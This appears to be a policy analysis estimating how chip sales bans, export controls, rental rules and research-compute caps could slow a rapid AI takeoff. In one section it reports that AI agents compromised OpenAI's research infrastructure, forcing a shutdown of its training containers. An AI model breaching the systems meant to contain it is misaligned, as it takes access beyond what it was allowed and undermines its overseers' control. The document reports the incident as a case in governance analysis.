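| Delivery and installation | a few weeks to 3 months |

The first three times are rough industry norms and vary from product to product. The last is based on CoreWeave's experience in 2025. Altogether, a chip takes about six to ten months to go from blank wafer to operation, and it is usually sold somewhere in the middle of that period.

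If a worldwide ban on chip sales began on 1 January 2027, about 41 million H100e would be operating that day, assuming a deployment lag of one quarter. Companies would still install the 11 million they had already bought, so the installed base would grow to 52 million by the end of March and then stop growing.

A ban on starting new wafers would take much longer to have an effect. If it takes six months to turn a blank wafer into a sold chip, factories would have about 32 million H100e in progress on 1 January. Once companies had installed these chips as well, the installed base would reach 84 million, more than double its size on the day of the ban.

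Cutting off high-bandwidth memory would stop the supply of new chips sooner than stopping wafer production would, because packaging plants can't finish a processor without the memory. Li and Bye treat it as the main limit on how much AI hardware the industry can make, so manufacturers probably don't have large reserves of it. The last chips would come into use perhaps three to six months after the memory ran out.

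Li and Bye also warn that data-centre construction could delay the use of new chips. If companies have chips that still need buildings and power, they can keep installing them for longer after sales stop, so a halt in sales takes longer to have any effect.

### Three takeoffs

A halt has no effect on the installed base until the chips already on their way have arrived. After that, the base is smaller than it would have been by a share of

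1 − *g*^(−(*t* − *d*)/12)

where *t* is the number of months since the halt began and *d* is the delay before it affects installations. For a ban on sales, *d* is the deployment lag. The three cases below start from the 41 million H100e that would be operating on 1 January 2027, and assume 2.6-fold growth and a one-quarter lag unless they say otherwise.

**A three-month takeoff starting now.** If governments ban all chip sales on 1 January, when the takeoff begins, the installed base still grows from 41 million to 52 million H100e by the end of March, the same as without a ban, because companies had already bought every chip they install in those months. To prevent that growth, governments would have to stop companies from installing chips they already own. That would leave the base 21% smaller at the end of the takeoff, but it would reduce the total computing done over the three months by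 only about 11%, because new chips arrive gradually.

In a twelve-month takeoff starting now, the installed base would reach about 107 million H100e by the end of 2027 without a ban. With a ban, it would stop growing at 52 million in March and end the year 51% smaller than it would have been. The total computing done over the year would fall by only about 26%, because most of the gap opens late in the year. If the most important research happens in the first few months, the ban would do little to slow it.

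A longer lag weakens the ban. With a lag of two quarters, the base starts the year at 32 million and does not reach 52 million until June. It ends the year 38% smaller than it would have been without the ban. A ban on new wafers, with a total delay of nine months, would cut the year-end base by 21% but the year's total computing by only 4%.

**A six-month takeoff starting in two years.** This takeoff runs from January to June 2029, but the ban on sales still begins in January 2027. Developers enter the takeoff with 52 million H100e, as in the other cases, which is 19% of the roughly 277 million they would have without the ban. That share would be 15% if the ban stopped installations immediately and 24% if it stopped them after a two-quarter lag.

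If research speed is proportional to the number of chips, work that would have taken six months would take about two years and eight months. The takeoff would probably also start later, because developers would have had fewer chips for research in 2027 and 2028.

The table shows how much smaller the base would be in each case. The first results column covers a measure that stops installations immediately, the next two cover bans on sales, and the last covers a ban on new wafers.

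| Takeoff | No delay | One quarter | Two quarters | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, starting now (at the end) | 21% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twelve months, starting now (at the end) | 62% | 51% | 38% | 21% |
| Six months, starting in two years (at the start) | 85% | 81% | 76% | 70% |
| Six months, starting in two years (at the end) | 91% | 88% | 85% | 81% |

If a ban on chip sales began on the first day of the 2029 takeoff, the installed base at the end of the six-month takeoff would be only 21% smaller than without the ban. If the ban began two years earlier, the base would be less than half as large as without it, even by the slowest measure of growth.

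Governments could greatly limit growth in the installed base with a measure much less extreme than a two-year halt in all AI chip sales. If they capped sales at the late-2026 level of about 11 million H100e a quarter, the base would reach about 129 million H100e by January 2029, less than half of the 277 million it would otherwise reach.

That comparison assumes that sales would otherwise keep growing. If sales level off on their own, the cap has no effect, and a complete halt would leave developers with 52 million H100e instead of 129 million, a cut of 60% rather than 81%.

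### Newer chips run more agents

Counting chips in H100e can understate what a halt would take away, because memory and the links between chips also limit how many agents the chips can run. By Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026), which accounts for both, Nvidia's GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, though it has only 2.5 times the peak 8-bit computing power, as Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports. The GB300, connected in groups of 72, has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the B300, connected in groups of eight, even though both use the same generation of silicon.

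Li reports in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, new chips add 46% to that capacity in three months instead of 27%, and 78% of the capacity at any time is less than a year old. In the 2029 takeoff, the sales ban would leave developers with only 7% of the capacity to run agents that they would otherwise have had.

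Automated researchers also need compute for experiments, and the index doesn't measure how well chips run them. Suppose experiment compute grew 2.6-fold a year and agent capacity grew 4.6-fold. If the two mattered equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, chips' combined contribution to research would grow about 3.5-fold a year, so new chips would add 36% in three months. That is still much less than a ninefold gain from software, and those chips would arrive even after a ban on sales.

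Rubin could make the next few deliveries unusually valuable. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin systems do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 systems. Suppose a developer ran all its agents on GB300s and had no spare power. If it replaced the GB300s that use 5% of its power with Rubins that did 30 times as much work per megawatt, it could run almost 2.5 times as many agents. If the Rubins did only five times as much, it could run 20% more. If the larger figure holds up in practice, a fairly small delivery could matter even in a short takeoff.

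The thirtyfold gain is a best case from the company that sells the chips, and the actual gain depends on how fast each agent has to run. In results published in November, a Rubin system handled 1,536 requests at once at about 32 tokens a second each. With only five requests, each got about 161 tokens a second. A developer in a hurry might want fewer, faster agents, because some research steps have to happen in order. Rubin's advantage at those speeds could be larger or smaller.

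New chip generations can take over sales quickly. Blackwell chips made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of its compute revenue in the next quarter. If Rubin sales grow as quickly, a ban on sales in early 2027 would leave the world with few Rubin chips, but by early 2028 companies would already have installed many.

Developers can also run more agents on the chips they already have. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested a server with eight B300s on real coding sessions. When the server used only the memory attached to its chips, 60% of its input processing repeated work it had done earlier in the session. With shared storage for the results of that work, the same chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens an hour. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the industry needs about ten months of new chips to get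 the same gain.

The test covered one server, and WEKA sells storage. Frontier developers probably already avoid much of this repeated work, so they would gain less. Better scheduling software can also help. One system, TaiChi, handled up to 40% more requests within set time limits than the best existing methods. Improvements like these can continue during a halt because they don't need new AI chips, though WEKA's method does need storage drives.

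### How fast an unreplaced base would shrink

Without new deliveries, companies could not replace their old chips. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, and the difference between three and six would matter a lot in a long halt.

Most chips in a fast-growing base are young, so few are near the end of their lives. At 2.6-fold annual growth, only 6% of all the computing power ever sold is more than three years old. If every chip lasted exactly three years and deliveries stopped, the base would lose 10% of its computing power in the first year and 35% by the end of the second. If every chip lasted six years, it would lose less than 1% and about 2% by the same points.

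Chips don't all fail on schedule. If they failed at random at a constant rate, young chips would fail as often as old ones, and the installed base would shrink faster.

| Average life and pattern of failure | Lost in 3 months | Lost in 1 year | Lost in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years, all at the same age | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 3 years, all at the same age | 2% | 10% | 35% |
| 6 years, at random | 4% | 15% | 28% |
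| 3 years, at random | 8% | 28% | 49% |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same power and space. During a halt there would be no newer chips to make room for, so owners would keep old ones running longer. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Companies could also repair servers with parts from broken ones, although they would eventually run short if the halt covered parts too.

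Chip ageing would hardly affect a three-month takeoff, but it could matter a good deal after a two-year halt. For the 2029 takeoff, it would cut the installed base from 19% of its expected size to 18% if chips last six years and all fail at the same age, or to about 10% if they last three years on average and fail at random.

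## How long export controls and production limits take to work

A ban on chip sales starts to affect data centres after about three months if it takes effect immediately and has no loopholes. Real controls have been much slower. Officials take months or years to notice a problem, agree on a rule and close the loopholes companies find, and buyers stock up in the meantime.

To work out how long a supply measure takes, one can estimate five dates:

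1. when officials see that they need to act;
2. when a rule legally binds sellers;
3. when the target uses up its stockpiles and the deliveries already under way;
4. when the target first has fewer chips running than it would have had;
5. when its models first become worse, or arrive later, than they would have.

The last two dates are always rough because nobody can observe the chips or models a country would have had without the restrictions. The table gives approximate dates for three US measures against China.

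| | A800 and H800 chips | H20 chip | High-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem apparent | December 2022 | about spring 2024 | by mid-2024 |
| Rule in force | October 2023 | April 2025, reversed in July | December 2024 |
| Bought beforehand | up to about $9 billion worth | about 1 million chips | about a year's supply |
| Fewer chips running | from early 2024 | from mid-2025 | from spring 2026 |
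| Effect on models | none obvious by January 2025 | unclear | unclear |

### The 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Officials knew this would block Nvidia's leading chip, the A100, and its upcoming H100. They expected Chinese buyers to buy the V100, a chip from 2017, instead, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that complied.

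CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains how Nvidia adapted its chips to export controls very quickly. The chips contain electrical fuses that Nvidia can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off a faulty part. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links to other chips without reducing their processing power, then sold them to China as A800s. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, needed only a minor redesign.

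Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't block the A800 and H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the year ending that month exceeded $9 billion, including some chips that buyers rarely use for AI. Chinese companies could buy the H800, which came out after the A800, for only about seven months, according to IFP, an American think tank.

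Those months still mattered more than a year later. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it said it had trained on H800s. The final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours. SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek has at least 10,000 H800s, and 10,000 could finish the run in about 12 days. DeepSeek could also use chips bought before the controls, because its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022.

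CSIS considers DeepSeek's models from the winter of 2024–25 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. It attributes much of this success to flaws in the first version of the export controls. In January 2025, 27 months after the controls began, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was still building strong models with chips it had bought legally.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much weaker by the measures in the US rules. It has about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit computing power, so a million H20s count as 150,000 H100e. But its memory is larger and faster than the H100's. IFP reports that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, so a million H20s can do as much inference as 1.2 million H100s.

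The US government wrote its export limits when inference played a small part in developing new models. Developers now rely on inference to generate training data and to train models by trial and error. IFP says that almost a year before the ban, industry researchers could see that chips like the H20 would be crucial.

By early 2025, Chinese companies had about a million Nvidia H20 chips and had ordered another 1.3 million for $16 billion. The US government then told Nvidia that the exports broke an existing rule on supercomputers. It didn't have to write a new rule, so the ban took effect almost at once and stopped the order.

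Three months later the government told Nvidia it could resume sales, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, because official Nvidia exports had paused.

### Chip sales up to December 2026

The next change loosened the controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, began to consider applications to sell the H200 to China case by case. Until then it had refused almost all such applications. The H200 has the same peak computing power as the H100 and more memory, so it is far better than the H20 for training.

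Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Despite these approvals, a US official told Congress in mid-July that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

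By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It did not approve the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent until August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies first received a significant number of chips seven months after the United States loosened its controls.

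Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. If the $2.4 billion had covered all 600,000, they would have sold for at most $4,000 each, a third of what Chinese companies agreed to pay for H20s. So either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of the chips as sales or the count is too high.

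If the count is right, the Hong Kong stockpile is about as large as everything SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Beijing might respond to a takeoff by letting the chips in, and Chinese companies could then have them running within a few months, even under a ban on new sales.

Congress may soon tighten the controls again. In July lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defence act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last senator whose approval the bills needed gave it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bills are not yet law. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months. Lawmakers dropped a similar measure from the 2025 defence act after Nvidia lobbied against it.

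Passing a law takes longer than issuing an agency notice, and one such notice stopped H20 sales almost immediately. But an administration can withdraw a notice within months, whereas only Congress can repeal a law. A law's durability is valuable for a measure that must stay in place for years before it has much effect.

### Memory and chipmaking equipment

A government can block a rival's chip production instead of its purchases of finished chips. This takes longer to work because the rival's factories keep running on the parts and machines they already have.

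High-bandwidth memory was an obvious target for export controls. Epoch AI found that this memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor limited how many AI chips the world could make in 2025. The United States restricted sales of the memory to China in December 2024, but the plans had leaked almost six months earlier. IFP says Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. If Huawei then used the memory at a steady rate, the stockpile ran out around December 2025. The last chips made with it would have started work three to six months later, in the spring of 2026. The controls therefore took 15 to 18 months to reduce the number of chips running in China, or nearly two years counting from the leak.

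Huawei got round controls on processors too, using shell companies to buy more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. IFP estimated that Huawei's stockpiles would be enough for about a million of its Ascend 910C chips. Each has about 60% of an H100's performance at inference, so together they would match about 600,000 H100s for that work.

These stockpiles delayed the shortage but didn't prevent it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will still have 11 times as much in 2028, after Chinese factories have expanded. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory will rise from almost 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios suggests that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times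 as much in 2028.

Huawei's chips lag partly because its manufacturing partner can't make circuits as small as TSMC's. The United States and its allies don't let China buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits, but its first AI chip built this way isn't due until 2030.

Equipment controls can therefore hold back a rival for many years, but new ones take a long time to start working. Another bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. If it became law this month, those rules would be due in May 2027. If a Chinese factory needs six to twelve months to install a new machine and get it working well, and the resulting chips need another six to ten months to reach a data centre, blocking machines that would have arrived in May 2027 would start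 to reduce the number of running chips some time between May 2028 and March 2029.

China is still buying many machines. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from the country, Faisal reports. The MATCH Act could restrict repairs and maintenance of machines already in Chinese factories, which would work sooner than stopping new sales. But negotiators have softened that part of the bill to let companies such as ASML service restricted machines with US government permission.

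### A cap on world production

Unlike export controls, a cap on world chip production would also slow American developers, and smugglers could not get around it because the extra chips would not exist.

Few people publicly advocate limiting chip production. People who want to slow AI everywhere, such as Amodei or Larsen and Dean, have mostly proposed limits on how companies use their chips.

A production cap would need the cooperation of at least the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, which could take years to arrange. Buyers would have little chance to stockpile in the meantime because chip factories already sell everything they make. Huawei was able to buy a year's supply of memory in advance because it was a small customer in a large market. China might refuse to join, but for several years its output would be too small to replace much of the lost production.

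A bigger difficulty is that a cap limits the world's total supply of chips but not the share that frontier developers get. The five main developers used about 38% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If they kept that share and sales kept growing, they would have about 41 million H100e by the end of 2027. If governments instead held sales at their late-2026 level of about 11 million H100e a quarter, they could still reach 41 million by raising their share of new chips from 38% to 57%. Prices would rise, and other users, such as universities and smaller companies, would get fewer chips.

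By January 2029, the leading developers would need slightly more than all the chips made under the production cap. So such a cap could take more than a year to slow them unless it came with a rule about who gets the chips.

### What the controls have achieved

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. If companies had bought about 41 million H100 equivalents by September 2026, China's share would be about 4 million.

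The gap is also large at individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it gets only about 480 H100e per megawatt, roughly half what OpenAI was getting at the end of 2025.

The controls explain only part of the gap. American companies would probably own most of the world's AI chips even without the controls, because they spend far more. The four largest cloud companies planned to invest $320 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. In 2026 Beijing also blocked hundreds of thousands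 of H200s that Washington had approved.

The figures could also understate what Chinese developers can use. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats estimates of China's computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only systems researchers could verify. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, although a US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts this.

The best evidence that the controls made a difference is the chips that companies tried to sell to China and couldn't. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips in 2026, with nearly as much computing power in total as China had obtained since 2022, and BIS approved about a quarter of them. Some applicants may have asked for more than they expected to sell, and Beijing might have blocked the chips anyway. But China could hardly have made that many itself. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million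 H200s would provide more computing power than the country could produce before 2028 or 2029. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Smugglers got some banned Nvidia chips into China. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, long denied this but admitted it to the Senate on 3 December 2026. Enforcement can also be slow. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether a customer called Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, but Nvidia kept selling to the company until June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

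Smuggling seems to have grown as the rules got stricter. According to CSIS, almost nobody smuggled chips on a large scale while the A800 and H800 were legal, because those chips were good enough. SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek later acquired at least 10,000 H100s, which nobody could legally sell to China. Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling is somewhat higher than those of other researchers, but the ranges overlap.

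Smuggling can undermine a ban on finished chips, but it does less to help Huawei make its own chips. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

### Supply controls as preparation

The best argument for supply controls is that they help determine who has the most chips when a takeoff begins, since a short takeoff leaves no time to catch up. Suppose the United States enters a takeoff with seven times China's chips and equally good software, and research speed is proportional to the number of chips. If American software becomes nine times as efficient in three months, Chinese software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient in the same period. The combined American advantage in chips and software grows from sevenfold to almost fiftyfold.

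Blackwells run far more agents than older chips, so export controls that kept Blackwells out of China would make the American advantage in automated researchers even larger.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that relying on export controls puts too much weight on hardware. Smugglers evade the rules, and developers short of chips find ways to use fewer, as DeepSeek did. The paper adds that countries also compete to adopt AI, which often takes only small models, and that US policy changes too often for allies to plan around it.

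DeepSeek is good evidence that more efficient algorithms can partly make up for having fewer chips. Its models were only about six months behind the best American ones, a much smaller gap than the difference in chips would suggest. But CSIS points out that American developers can adopt the same techniques, and that they use what they save to train better models. A more efficient algorithm makes every chip more useful, so developers with the most chips benefit most.

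That reply assumes each country has to make its own discoveries during the takeoff. If China could steal or quickly copy American software, it would need only a sevenfold gain in efficiency to make up for having a seventh of the chips. In the example above, American software improves that much in less than three months, so China would never be more than about three months behind. Chip controls are therefore far more useful if American developers can keep their algorithms secret.

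The argument about adopting AI matters more over a decade than during a takeoff lasting a few months. The United States could lead in chips at the start of a takeoff even if Chinese businesses had adopted small models faster. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power and expects governments to keep using them. It wants governments to add limits on large training runs and checks on who uses advanced models, so its objection is to relying on chip controls alone.

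Export controls can make a Chinese takeoff slower and smaller, but China probably already has enough chips to start one once its models are good enough. Its four million H100e is more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies used half of it for inference, they could run about 29 million digital workers under Epoch AI's median assumptions. The real number would probably be much lower, because many of the chips are old or designed for other work, and they belong to competing companies. But Beijing could order those companies to pool them.

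Chatham House's complaint about changes in policy is harder to answer. Most of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old, so a rival needs only a year or two of unrestricted buying to recover much of what earlier controls denied it. If the 18-month ban on Blackwells became law this month, it would expire in mid-2028 unless Congress extended it. Chinese companies could then spend a year buying the newest chips before a takeoff that began in mid-2029.

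## What can be done about chips already installed

Limits on chip supply don't affect chips that are already running. To slow a takeoff that has begun, someone has to change who uses the installed chips or what they use them for. The table compares four ways to do this. The speeds are rough guesses, except those for rental rules and developers' own restrictions, which both have precedents from 2026.

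| Measure | Who can act | Authority | Speed | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict who may rent chips | US government, against Chinese and some other foreign companies | Existing export law | Days for new services, 90 days for existing ones | Data-centre owners' customer records |
| Order owners to cut off a developer | The government where the chips are | Probably a new law | Days once the power exists | Electricity use, site inspections |
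| Cap the compute a developer uses for AI research | Government, or developers by agreement | New law or a contract | Months to set up | Records of what each chip is doing |
| Restrict one's own research | The developer | None needed | Same day | Outside evaluators, if the developer admits them |

A remote off switch built into chips could work faster than any of these measures. But according to Chatham House, the proposed Chip Security Act would only require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised locations.

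### Rules on who may rent chips

A Chinese company that can't import an Nvidia chip can still rent one in another country and use it remotely. A US rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting round the limits on shipping chips this way (BIS, 2026).

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. It applies to chips delivered earlier if the owner later starts renting them to such customers.

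"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100e. At 30% of peak performance, that many chips would take about seven years to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so nobody could train a frontier model in a useful time while staying below the limit.

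Running agents takes much less compute. By Epoch AI's median estimate, 760 H100e could support about 11,000 digital workers. If a capable researcher needs 100 times as many tokens, the number falls to about 110. The rule counts together the chips in data centres that share work over a network, but a company could rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites and run separate groups of agents at each.

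Data centres that already served Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they may "face future export restrictions". That threat matters to an owner that needs to keep buying American chips, but it would matter much less in a takeoff that might be over within three months, which is about the length of the grace period.

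Compliance depends mostly on what owners know about their customers. BIS can require such information, as it did in a January 2026 Federal Register rule on licences to sell chips. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the applicant must list any who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are. A front company could still hide the real user. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

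The same article gives the best available evidence of how much rented chips matter. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told reporters that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If release times depended only on compute, the longer interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's usable compute is abroad.

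This is a company's expectation, reported anonymously, and the effect has not been measured. Other things are also slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its November release date for a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The new rule could push the release into 2027.

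Still, cutting off rentals works much faster than controls on parts or equipment, because nobody can stockpile hours on a rented chip. Huawei could stockpile a year's supply of memory before the 2024 ban, but Moonshot could at most rush its training runs before the deadline.

The chips keep running, and Asian data centres have approached American companies to replace their Chinese customers. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour, though the fall may have other causes. If American developers take over these chips, the rule will hold back China but slightly speed up the leaders, so it won't help anyone who wants to slow AI everywhere.

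### Orders to data-centre owners

A government that wanted to slow a leading American AI company could order the owners of the chips it uses to stop serving it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, and ownership is concentrated enough that orders to fewer than ten companies could cut off most of it.

The November rule gives no such power over chips that serve American developers at home. BIS also seems reluctant to interrupt running data centres. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that genuine operators otherwise following the rules did not have to stop ongoing activity. Ordering an American owner to cut off an American developer would probably require a new law or an untested use of emergency powers, and either could challenge the order in court.

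An order to switch chips off is easy to check. A million H100e of the kind OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 draws about 1,060 megawatts when busy, as much as a large power station produces, so an inspector could tell from their electricity use whether most had stopped. An order to stop serving one developer is harder to check, because the chips could use just as much electricity serving another customer.

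Google, Meta and SpaceX own many of the chips their own AI teams use. Each company would have to enforce a government order on itself, so the government would need inspectors inside the companies. If the government cut off only developers that rent chips, it would give the lead to those that own them.

Shutting off a developer's chips also cuts off its customers. A government might hesitate to do that to hospitals, banks and its own agencies on evidence that a takeoff may have begun. It could instead order the developer to shut off only some of its chips. If the developer lost half its chips and split the loss proportionally between research and customers, research would run at about half its former pace. But the developer would have a strong incentive to protect research at its customers' expense, so a partial cut would work only if it came with a rule limiting research.

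### What happened when OpenAI restricted itself

OpenAI tried two kinds of restriction in the summer of 2026, and both left the chips in place. After finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training on 20 July. Containers are isolated environments in which a model can run code and use tools. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, depended on the service.

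OpenAI soon restored the service with tighter restrictions, but the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Most of the Astra-class training that continued between 20 July and 6 August was meant to test the new safeguards.

The second restriction applied only to Astra-class models. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by another 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

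These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the affected work. The restriction freed about 15% of the total, but other models took up nearly 13%, so total use fell by only about 2%.

How much this slowed OpenAI depends on how much the other work contributed to frontier progress. If training other models contributed half as much per chip as Astra-class work, the loss was equivalent to cutting Astra-class work by 34% and leaving the freed chips idle. If it contributed just as much, the equivalent cut was only 9%. OpenAI published no measure of progress that settles this. It reported that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but its available compute had also grown.

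The data cover one week under a security rule that researchers could satisfy by moving their work. A permanent ban might have left them with fewer useful alternatives, or given them time to find better ones. OpenAI says the pattern is "consistent with" substitution, and that researchers described finding other uses for the chips.

The July shutdown had a broader effect because it affected a service that many kinds of training needed. Restricting a single model leaves everything needed for research on other models in place. To slow automated research overall, a rule would have to limit the total compute available for it, or something else that all of it depends on.

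### Capping the compute used for research

Larsen and Dean propose letting companies use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. The limit would apply to research on all models combined, so a developer could not get around it by switching models.

For OpenAI, with 5 to 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, the cap would be about 0.75 to 1.05 million. OpenAI was using about 0.9 million for research a year earlier. If it still uses half of its compute for research, the cap would cut its research compute by 70%. Once AI does most of the research, the automated researchers and their experiments would have to share the capped chips. Cutting the compute for both by 70% would stretch a six-month takeoff to about 20 months.

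But a percentage cap allows more compute as a developer adds chips. If OpenAI's compute kept growing fourfold a year, a 15% cap would allow its late-2026 level of research compute after about ten months. Setting the cap at a fixed number of chips or halting new supply would prevent this. A percentage cap therefore slows a long takeoff much more if governments also restrict chip sales.

The cap's effect on experiments would be easier to predict than its effect on the number of automated researchers. If OpenAI used its whole allowance to run automated researchers, it could run anywhere from about 13,000 to 13 million, depending on how many tokens each one needs.

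Developers already keep some of the records an inspector would need. OpenAI could chart its chip use by model class and by week. Anthropic proposes to publish how it allocates compute and plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations see its internal systems and data.

Classifying the work that chips do is harder than counting the chips. The same model can write code for a paying customer or for the developer's next training run, and the two jobs look alike from outside. If 85% of OpenAI's compute has to serve other purposes, some of its customers could be start-ups doing AI research, possibly ones that OpenAI partly owns. Chatham House suggests controlling who may run which queries, and at what scale. This would help, but it would also require companies to look closely at what their customers do.

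### Waiting periods and limits on pretraining

Other proposals limit models instead of chips. One is a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has set its wait at 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh explains that the model can still do safety and security work during Anthropic's wait.

A new leading model takes about three months to train, so a 14-day wait makes each generation about 15% longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this badly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add a substantial 12 to 18 months.

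Making developers wait before they use each new generation of AI for research would slow a fast takeoff more than a slow one. If training time fell to one month, a 90-day wait would make each generation take four months. Even if training took almost no time, a developer could use at most about four new generations a year for research. New chips would not raise that limit, though they would increase the computing power allowed under a percentage cap.

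Two things weaken this law. During the wait, the previous model can keep doing research on all of the developer's chips, just as other models took over Astra's chips. A developer could also improve a model in many small steps after its main training. Amodei wants the law to cover "significantly more capable" models, so it would need to define when these steps add up to one.

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Final training runs have been a small share of research spending, at least at OpenAI, so the chips can still be used for plenty of other work during a six-week delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. That may slow work on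 capabilities more than the delay does, unless AI can do the work those staff were doing.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

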